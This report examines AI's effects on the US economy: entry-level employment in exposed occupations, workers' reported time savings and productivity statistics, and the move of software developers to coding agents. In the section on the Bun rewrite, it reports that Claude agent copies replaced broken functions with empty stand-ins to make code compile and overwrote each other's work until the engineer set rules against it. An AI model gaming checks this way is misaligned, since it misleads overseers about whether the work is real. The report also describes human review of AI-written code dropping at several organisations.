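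**Pandemic over-hiring.** Companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back, especially in technology. Leaving out either technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the payroll result. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and its peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased the earlier rise by November 2022. If it were only a correction of the boom, it should have stopped then.

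**Remote work.** Experienced staff can work from home more easily than beginners, who learn by watching colleagues, so firms that went remote may have lost interest in training juniors. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In the payroll data, the same adjustment weakens the link only a little, and the pattern also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home. But Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work. Remote work remains a serious alternative explanation, and it may be impossible to separate from AI by comparing occupations, because firms that went remote were also more likely to adopt AI later.

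Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of AI exposure. With each, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed, so the pattern doesn't depend on one ranking. Other results vary with the method. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, ranked occupations by actual use of Claude and found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023. They found most of the damage among low-paid service workers and did not find that top earners' wages suffered. Their employment finding covers whole occupations, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using payroll data, also found little effect.

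Adjusting for education matters most. It cuts the gap by half or more, and in the larger set of firms the remaining 5.9 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Graduates may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, blames a long-term oversupply of graduates as well as AI, according to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*. Alternatively, AI may be replacing what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. Young workers in exposed occupations with few graduates have also lost ground, which suggests that a glut of graduates isn't the full explanation.

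Occupations exposed to AI began losing ground in mid-2020, before ChatGPT's release, as the pandemic boom unwound. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction for over-hiring would have stopped once employment returned to its earlier level. That is a good argument against over-hiring as the explanation, but a weaker one against slow changes such as remote work, which began in 2020 and could have pushed employment below that level. The timing fits AI better with their added controls. SIEPR notes that the fall in entry-level employment is then not notable until 2024, when both AI models and their use had advanced a great deal.

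The national size of the gap is uncertain too. ADP's clients are larger than average firms, and the sample contains more exposed jobs than the country does. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The survey's figure is not statistically different from zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers gaining. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain part of the difference. The economists also found that their estimates within individual firms became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved the data. They wrote in *No Widespread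 Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this "raises legitimate questions" about cause and about the wider economy.

AI probably accounts for some of the recent widening, particularly in office industries, because interest rates and over-hiring don't explain it well and the losses occur where people hand work over to AI. AI is unlikely to account for the full 19%, and if education is a separate cause, it could account for less than half of it.

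### Whose experience the average hides

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% therefore removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). Total employment grew by 6% over the same period, so the loss is hard to see in the total. Altman had reason to be relieved in May 2026 that there had been no wave of layoffs, but someone who graduated that month had a much harder time getting a first job in one of these occupations than someone who had graduated four years earlier.

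Losses also vary among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found steeper average declines for young women than for young men, because more women work in the exposed jobs that are shrinking. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 21% in the western United States and 7% in the South. It fell by 19% in the states where people use Claude most. In occupations with few college graduates, the gap between more and less exposed workers extends to about age 30, so experience seems to protect people without degrees at a later age than it protects graduates.

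People with secure jobs may notice none of this, which fits the polls in which most workers expected AI to reduce jobs but few feared for their own. They may notice later, when their firms need new senior staff. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. Hospitals already face a version of this problem. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation, includes interviews with hospital managers and medical coders, who turn patients' records into billing codes. It reports that AI has taken over the simpler records on which beginners used to learn. The hospitals now need more expertise, but the training that produced it was already weak and is getting weaker.

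## Productivity: hours saved and economic output

AI has made some customer-support workers about 15% faster, but workers' estimates of the time it saves them imply that it had added only 1% to 2% to American output by mid-2026. A gain on one task raises national output by a smaller percentage because most jobs contain many other tasks and most workers do not use AI in a given week. Some of those who do use it also keep the saved time for themselves instead of producing more.

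### Gains measured at work

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, mostly over the winter of 2020–21, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. During text chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work dropped a little. The company did not randomly choose who got the assistant first, but comparing the same agents before and after they got it accounts for most of the differences between agents.

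Support agents solve customers' problems all day, so a tool that speeds up this task speeds up most of their job. If 2% of a country's workers were support agents and each became 15% more productive, the whole workforce would get only 0.3% more work done. Even that assumes customers have more problems to bring, or that companies find other work for the agents they no longer need.

The gain is smaller in office jobs, which mix many tasks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, a team that included Microsoft researchers, reports on a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. The team randomly chose which workers would get an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the trial, the 80% of chosen workers who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week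 and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks these workers did.

Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, a respectable saving. But while a worker can speed up her email on her own, she needs colleagues to agree before changing how the team runs meetings or approves documents. Both studies also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they may understate what current tools can do.

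### What workers say they save

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) measures time savings across the whole workforce using workers' own estimates. Respondents who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The answers are ranges, from less than one extra hour to more than four, and people who did not use AI count as saving nothing. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate total savings at 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024, 1.6% in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026. The estimate was still 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest available.

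Most of the rise in total hours saved came from new users. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported that people who used AI saved 5.4% of their hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI in the previous week. If they worked average hours, they saved about 5.5% of their time. The average user's saving hardly changed between the two estimates, even though the models improved greatly. New users may be lowering the average and masking gains among earlier users.

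These answers could be too high. People have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may forget the minutes they spent checking and correcting its output. In the second quarter of 2026, people spent 6.3% of all work hours using AI. If AI saved a further 2.2%, the assisted work would have taken 8.5% without it, so AI cut the time by about a quarter. By comparison, the support agents' 15% gain cut their time per problem by about 13%. The survey figure is therefore plausible but somewhat high.

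A smaller worry is that respondents are not a random sample of Americans, since they belong to a commercial online panel and receive part of a $5.50 payment per survey. However, their answers closely match government surveys on hours, earnings and job tenure, and the share using ChatGPT is close to that in a survey that recruited people by postal address (Equitable Growth).

Answers could also be too low. The top range is "more than four hours", and a third of people who use AI every day save at least four, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). The survey cannot distinguish heavy users who save five hours from those who save fifteen. Poleg notes that people may overlook small savings. Some people use AI to do a better job in the same time, which the question does not measure. It also misses tasks that a firm has automated completely,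 because the worker who used to do them may no longer be there to answer.

AI companies publish larger numbers. OpenAI claimed in a 2025 report on its business customers that AI saved employees 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds*. Fortune (2026) reports a similar figure, nearly an hour a day, from economists at Goldman Sachs. The average AI user in the RPS saved about 26 minutes in an eight-hour day. Firms that pay for AI at scale are likely to be those where it helps most, so the larger and smaller figures could both be right, but only the RPS figure describes the ordinary user.

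### From saved hours to output

Economists often write output as Y = A × K^(1−a) × L^a, where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the amount of work done, a is labour's share of output and A is everything else that affects output. If AI lets people do s per cent more work in the same hours and nothing else changes, output rises by about a × s per cent. Labour's share of output in American business was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If s is 2.17, output rises by 0.53 × 2.17, or about 1.15%.

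The formula multiplies by 0.53 because extra work adds less output when people share the same machines. If firms added capital to match the extra work, output would rise by the full 2.17%. Output per hour would also rise by that much if firms produced the same amount with fewer paid hours. In the RPS team's own model, savings of 1.4% in late 2024 translate into a potential productivity gain of 1.1%, which falls between the 0.53 and full-gain cases.

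All of these calculations assume that people use the time they save to do more work. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, on-the-job leisure rose by about a third of the time AI users said they saved. If Americans did the same, the gain would be smaller still.

| Assumption | Output gain by mid-2026 | Added to yearly growth since late 2024 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital fixed, a third of saved time lost to leisure | 0.8% | 0.2 |
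| Capital fixed, all saved time worked | 1.15% | 0.3 |
| Same ratio as the RPS team's model | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Capital grows in step | 2.2% | 0.5 |

The last column uses the rise in savings from 1.41% to 2.17% over a year and a half. The consulting firm McKinsey had estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 points to yearly productivity growth between 2023 and 2040, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The workers' answers suggest a gain already within that range. A gain of that size is unlikely to transform the economy within a few years.

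### What the official figures can show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now estimates that output per hour grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Growth was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth slowed while workers' reported time savings rose by half. AI could still have contributed between a tenth and a quarter of recent growth, but other forces must explain the slowdown.

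A contribution that small is hard to detect because revisions to the data are larger. In October 2025 the St. Louis Fed put productivity growth in 2024 at 2.3%, almost a point below the current figure. A large part of the change came in March 2026, when the BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged. Quarterly growth is even less steady. The BLS first estimated an annual rate of 0.8% for early 2026, then cut it to 0.3% in June (Quartz, 2026). By the third quarter the rate was 3.6% (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*).

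Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 (ANI), but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, thinks AI probably contributed but was not the only cause, because firms had been investing for years in many kinds of automation as labour and other costs rose. His staff estimated a 25% chance that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 (Musalem, 2026, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*). That estimate came before the strong third quarter.

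The mix of workers also changed. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article carried by The Nightly, notes that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. This raised average output per hour without anyone working faster. A sharp drop in temporary jobs had a similar effect.

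AI appears clearly in the national accounts as something firms buy. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and that investment in information processing equipment rose by 37.4%. A server counts as investment once a company installs it, even if nobody uses it productively. Strong growth driven by data centres is therefore evidence that firms expect AI to be profitable, but it is weak evidence of whether AI is already making their staff more productive.

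Labour's 53.0% share was also the lowest since the series began in 1947, and real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% in a year when productivity rose by 2.1%. The falling share is weak evidence about AI because, although economists would expect it to fall if machines were replacing workers, it had already been falling for decades before 2022.

### Industries that save more time

Industries whose workers report larger time savings have had faster productivity growth. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), from the RPS team, compares each industry's growth with its own earlier trend. Growth was 2.7 points higher on average for each extra percentage point of hours saved, according to SmartBrief.

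The size of this link is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. Saving 1% of hours can directly raise output per hour by about 1% at most, so at least 1.7 of the 2.7 points must come from something else. Full automation, which the survey misses, could explain part of that, as could differences between the industries that have nothing to do with AI. Use and savings are highest in information services and lowest in leisure and accommodation. Technology firms' staff cuts after the pandemic hiring boom would have raised their output per hour even without AI. Growth could also lead to AI use, if fast-growing industries have more money and more reason to try new tools.

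A Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the recent pickup in productivity, even as AI use spread across many more (Lichtenberg, *Fed study*, 2026). Wider AI use has not been enough by itself to raise an industry's productivity.

Productivity gains in a few industries can also have little effect on the economy as a whole. When one industry becomes more productive, its prices fall relative to others. People do not buy enough extra of its product to keep all its workers busy, so spending and labour move towards industries where productivity grows slowly. Cheaper insurance claims, for instance, leave a family with more to spend on childcare, which takes as many hours as before. Musalem cites this effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, as one reason why large gains in firms or occupations may barely raise the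 national average.

### What firms report

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Productivity could still have risen. If competing law firms all draft contracts faster and cut their fees, for example, clients benefit but profits stay the same.

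Firms describe larger gains from AI than their financial accounts show. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026) describes a May survey of businesses in its region. One professional services firm credited AI with supporting 35% revenue growth without extra staff. An accounting firm said AI had raised its capacity by 30% to 40% and reduced its need for a planned expansion, an example of AI eliminating jobs before they are filled. A law firm estimated that each lawyer saved two to three hours a week, which matches the average saving in the RPS. These are individual reports from firms that did well, and there is no comparison with similar firms that did not use AI. In the same survey, 34% of firms said only a small share of employees used AI regularly, and 25% were still testing it.

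Executives at listed companies mostly describe AI's productivity gains as still to come. Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan of the St. Louis Fed used an AI model to find statements about AI and productivity in nearly 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors (Lichtenberg). By the end of 2025, AI accounted for about 15% of all discussion of productivity. About 95% of those sentences described gains that executives expected, a share that had been steady since 2023. If the gains had been arriving, more executives should have been reporting them by 2025, especially as they have an incentive to give investors good news.

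### Why the gains may be late

Diffusion lag is the best-supported explanation. In March 2026, fewer than 19% of American business establishments used AI, and the Census Bureau's survey implied 22.3% six months later (Fortune). Ozkan points out that factories took several decades to reorganise around electric power. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The effect of computers did not appear in those statistics until the late 1990s. Kalyani says that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that a lag of three to five years for AI "would be a huge change".

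If every American worker used AI and saved 5.5% of their hours, as current users do, output would rise by about 3% with capital fixed, or 0.3 percentage points a year over ten years. The true figure would probably be lower, since many of those who do not use AI have jobs it helps with less. For a larger effect, each user would have to save much more time, and the average saving has been flat since late 2024.

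Reorganisation could produce that deeper gain, but it takes up working time first. In a hypothetical company, 100 people make 100 units of output a year. One year, ten of them stop their normal work to clean up data, train colleagues and rewrite procedures, and output falls to 90. Statisticians count the ten people's hours but do not count the new procedures as a product, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year everyone returns to normal work and makes 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28%, although the company is only 15% ahead of where it started. Brynjolfsson and colleagues described this dip and rise in 2021 as the productivity J-curve.

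Some evidence fits this explanation. Companies that talk positively about AI have raised their spending on research and equipment, a link Kalyani's team did not find when it first looked in 2024. In the St. Louis Fed's region, 38% of firms with little or no AI use blamed a lack of skills, data or technical infrastructure, all of which take time and money to build. The office trial is more direct evidence, because people changed what they could change alone, while the mix of tasks stayed the same.

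National productivity growth has been near its post-war average since 2022, with no visible dip so far, though other forces could be hiding a small one. The J-curve theory, which predicts a dip followed by a rise, is also hard to disprove before the predicted rise, because weak growth now would fit both the theory and a technology that never raises productivity. A better test would compare firms that redesigned their work around AI with similar firms that only bought licences, but none of the national surveys does that.

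Workers may also keep some of the time they save for themselves. The strongest evidence is the Korean survey, in which time saved had almost no relationship with extra output, though the survey relies on workers' memories. In the office trial, people finished their email sooner and worked less in the evening. Bick expects this to be temporary, because "sooner or later, firms will realize it" and demand more. Until then, workers benefit in a way that neither employers nor statisticians can see, because recorded output and paid hours stay the same.

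Some productivity gains from AI may never appear in economic statistics. Ozkan suggests that AI lowers the value of whatever it makes abundant, such as marketing copy or simple animation, so the gain disappears as prices fall. However, statisticians adjust revenue for price changes. If the price of an advert halves and they record the fall, twice as many adverts count as twice the output. The gain disappears only if they miss the fall in price, which is likely for custom work that has no standard price. Nobody has measured how much output the statistics miss this way.

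GDP mostly leaves out the value people get from using AI at home, because they pay little or nothing for it. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and Collis's team estimated this consumer surplus at $172 billion a year, or about half a per cent of American GDP. The estimate had grown by $56 billion in eight months, so counting the whole increase would have raised annual GDP growth over that period by about a quarter of a percentage point.

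## Software development

Software development is the occupation where AI has come closest to doing the whole job. Researchers who studied one company's records found that AI wrote almost none of the changes to its programs before June 2025 and about 90% of them by April 2026. Developers there went from writing code to telling AI agents what to write and checking the results. Economists who tracked software from coding to downloads found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

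### From completing lines to working alone

Before 2021, developers spent much of their day writing code. If an online shop's customers could not reset their passwords, for example, a developer would read the existing code to find the fault, write a correction and run the tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. She would open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before anyone merges it into the shared code. A colleague would read it, ask for improvements and approve it, and the company would include it in its next release.

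GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, sped up typing but did not change the steps of the job. It suggested the next few lines of code, which the developer could accept or ignore. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American company, access to Copilot was randomly assigned among 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026).

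From late 2022, developers could describe a function to ChatGPT and paste the answer into their programs, and newer editors such as Cursor could change several files on request. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that is in steep decline, surveys developers every year. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

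By 2025, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code could read a whole project, edit the files, run the tests and use the error messages to try again. The Decoder reported that 14% of developers in that year's Stack Overflow survey used agents daily, while 38% had no plans to use them.

### The break in November 2025

Several experienced programmers date a sudden change in how well AI could code to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 along with a version for coding. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such accounts on his blog, thinks the models improved only a little, but enough to solve much harder problems. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since".

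Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in The New York Times that an agent could now work for an hour and make a whole website or app that was flawed but credible. He rebuilt his own website, a job he would have paid someone $25,000 to do, and cleaned up a data set for which he would once have charged $350,000. His subscription cost $200 a month. Max Woolf, a sceptic, tried to make the new models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept completing them correctly.

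These people enjoy new tools, and Willison collected their posts because these matched what he had noticed himself. Most of them were working on their own projects, where no customer suffers if the code is hard to maintain. Their accounts are good evidence that something changed for enthusiasts that winter, but weak evidence of how much changed for everyone else.

A small improvement in a model can cause a sudden change in how people work. Suppose a task takes a developer four hours by hand, and she needs one hour to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, she has lost the hour and still has to do the task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating takes her 1 + 4(1 − p) hours on average, which is less than four only if p is above 25%. On a task with 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds 22% of the time, so delegating is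 slower on average. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and delegating takes her a little over two and a half hours on average. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why the smooth growth in ability that METR measured is compatible with the abrupt change Karpathy described.

Developers moved to agents within months. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work every week and 68% used them every day, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026). Claude Code's share had risen from 18% in January to 39%, and that of OpenAI's Codex from 3% to 16%. The 68% is not comparable with Stack Overflow's 14%, because Stack Overflow's respondents include people who do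 not program for a living, but the January figures also come from JetBrains.

### Supervising code

A developer with the password problem in 2026 might start by telling an AI agent what is wrong, what result she wants and how to check its work. While the agent looks for the cause, she starts another agent on a second task. She then reads and tests the proposed change, sends it back if something is wrong, and opens a pull request once it is right. Another AI tool may review the pull request before any colleague does.

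IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) summarises another JetBrains report, in which more than half of the employed developers who used agents had done over 60% of their development tasks with them in the previous month. The report found that 58% of developers spent more time reviewing AI's output, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. This may be because beginners have more to gain from AI, but they are also less able to spot its mistakes.

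### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer directed a rewrite of more than half a million lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. He had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year and would stop all other improvements in the meantime.

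He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with it how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first full draft didn't compile. After the copies sorted out how its parts depended on one another, about 16,000 errors remained, and they worked through these as a queue. They then did the same with failing tests until Bun's full test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on every platform.

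Sumner read the output and fixed the process. Early on, the copies overwrote one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, they replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins to make the code compile, so he added a rule for the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. The port would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. It introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, but the new version also corrected 128 bugs in the old one and ran 2% to 5% faster.

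Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in making its model look good. Willison (2026), an outsider, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any official release. This supports one part of Sumner's account, that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust port to its customers.

The task suited AI unusually well. The old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and Bun's tests worked for both versions because they were written in a third language. The person directing the agents had also built the original. A developer asked for a better checkout page has none of these advantages. Sumner says the team would never have attempted the port without AI, so it did not replace a year's work by three people.

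### Are developers faster?

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

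Developers who know their code very well may spend more time explaining it to a tool than the tool saves them. The trial provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code. It does show that developers can feel faster while working more slowly, which is a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

From August 2025 METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

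| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 original | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero, and METR (2026) called the results only very weak evidence of its size. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR offered $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to risk doing by hand. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger. METR had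 also cut pay from $150 an hour, which contributed to the problem. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis, gives a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and 5% to 25% depending on the context, though some of its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour large gains.

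The refusals may be more informative than the estimates. The typical American AI user would give up AI for a month for a small payment, while some of these developers would not work without it on half of their tasks, even for $50 an hour. They fit Altman's claim that wonders soon become routine, since agents had been good for a few months at most and working without them already felt like a hardship.

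Later self-reports are much higher than the trial results. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median reported change was three times in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in the value of work. Respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, although METR's trial that spring measured a slowdown among its participants. METR's staff, who knew about that gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

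### One company's doubling

The company in the opening example sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

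Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

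The AI-written share of pull requests rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 came out, but output grew more gradually. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and took roughly nine months to double. The researchers could not tie the gain to any particular model. An invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not inflating the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured how useful the added code was. The company gave developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see.

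### Reviewers could not keep up

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

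The company had relied on a colleague reading nearly every change, but within a year of the chief technology officer's message that was no longer the case. No damage is visible so far, since developers did not have to undo AI-written changes more often than other changes. But the reversal rate would not reveal code that works today and will be hard to change in three years.

Evidence from other companies is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites the software company Faros AI's records on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. Part of the increase may come from bigger pull requests, which would naturally contain more bugs each.

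Open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and developers with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of ordinary pull requests had a human review. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most extensive automation, the rate was already only about 50% before agents existed and later fell below 30%.

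### Why more code means fewer gains for users

The most striking figures on AI-written code come from AI companies. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Outsiders can't check either number, and each company decides what counts as AI-written. A line that a developer dictated almost word for word counts the same as one an agent devised alone. Web developers estimated that AI wrote 28% of their code in 2025 and 56% in 2026, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blogger's summary of a survey of 7,258 people.

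According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of research by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads.

Releases will almost inevitably grow less than code output. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time between an idea and its release, and deciding what to build, agreeing on a design, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole process takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of its former time, so the developer can release 1/0.77, or 1.3 times, as much. The 36% is an assumption chosen to make the two findings fit, but it is a believable share for a job with so much reading and discussion. The doubled review load at He's company suggests the other steps can even slow down.

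Downloads have lagged behind releases for other reasons too. People do not have more time for apps just because developers make more of them, so new releases compete for the same users. AI also makes it worthwhile to build software for very few people. Ford used Claude Code to finish side projects that had sat in folders for a decade, and these may be very useful to him even if no one else installs them. Downloads are also an incomplete measure of value because they leave out websites and the software that firms write for their own use. The finding shows that AI has not yet led to a surge in popular new programs.

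### Where the change was abrupt, and where it was not

The change at He's company meets the definition of abrupt. Within about ten months, writing code by hand stopped being the normal way to produce a change, and human review of nearly every change ended. Uber appears to have changed similarly. It says it gives more than 70% of its change requests to agents, but Libnanews points out that the requests vary greatly in size, so this doesn't mean AI does 70% of the work.

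Elsewhere the change was smaller. In the AI organisations' public projects, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI. This is a minimum, because developers can use AI without leaving traces. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes developers saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In the JetBrains survey, 54% of developers at small organisations said that more than 80% of their colleagues used AI, compared with 37% at large ones. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of Stack Overflow's 2026 respondents used no AI tools.

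The gains also varied with the age of the code. At He's company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The older projects also use older technology, so age itself may not be the cause. Many banks and public bodies run on far older code, and their developers may have felt little of the break that Karpathy described.

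### How developers feel about it

Developers who changed how they work are divided about the result. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 22% were happy at work, 33% were not happy and 45% were "complacent". Fewer were happy and more were unhappy than the year before. Among the complacent group, 21% cited burnout or fatigue, the most common reason. The survey does not show that AI caused the decline, since developers also complained of unclear priorities and faced a weak job market.

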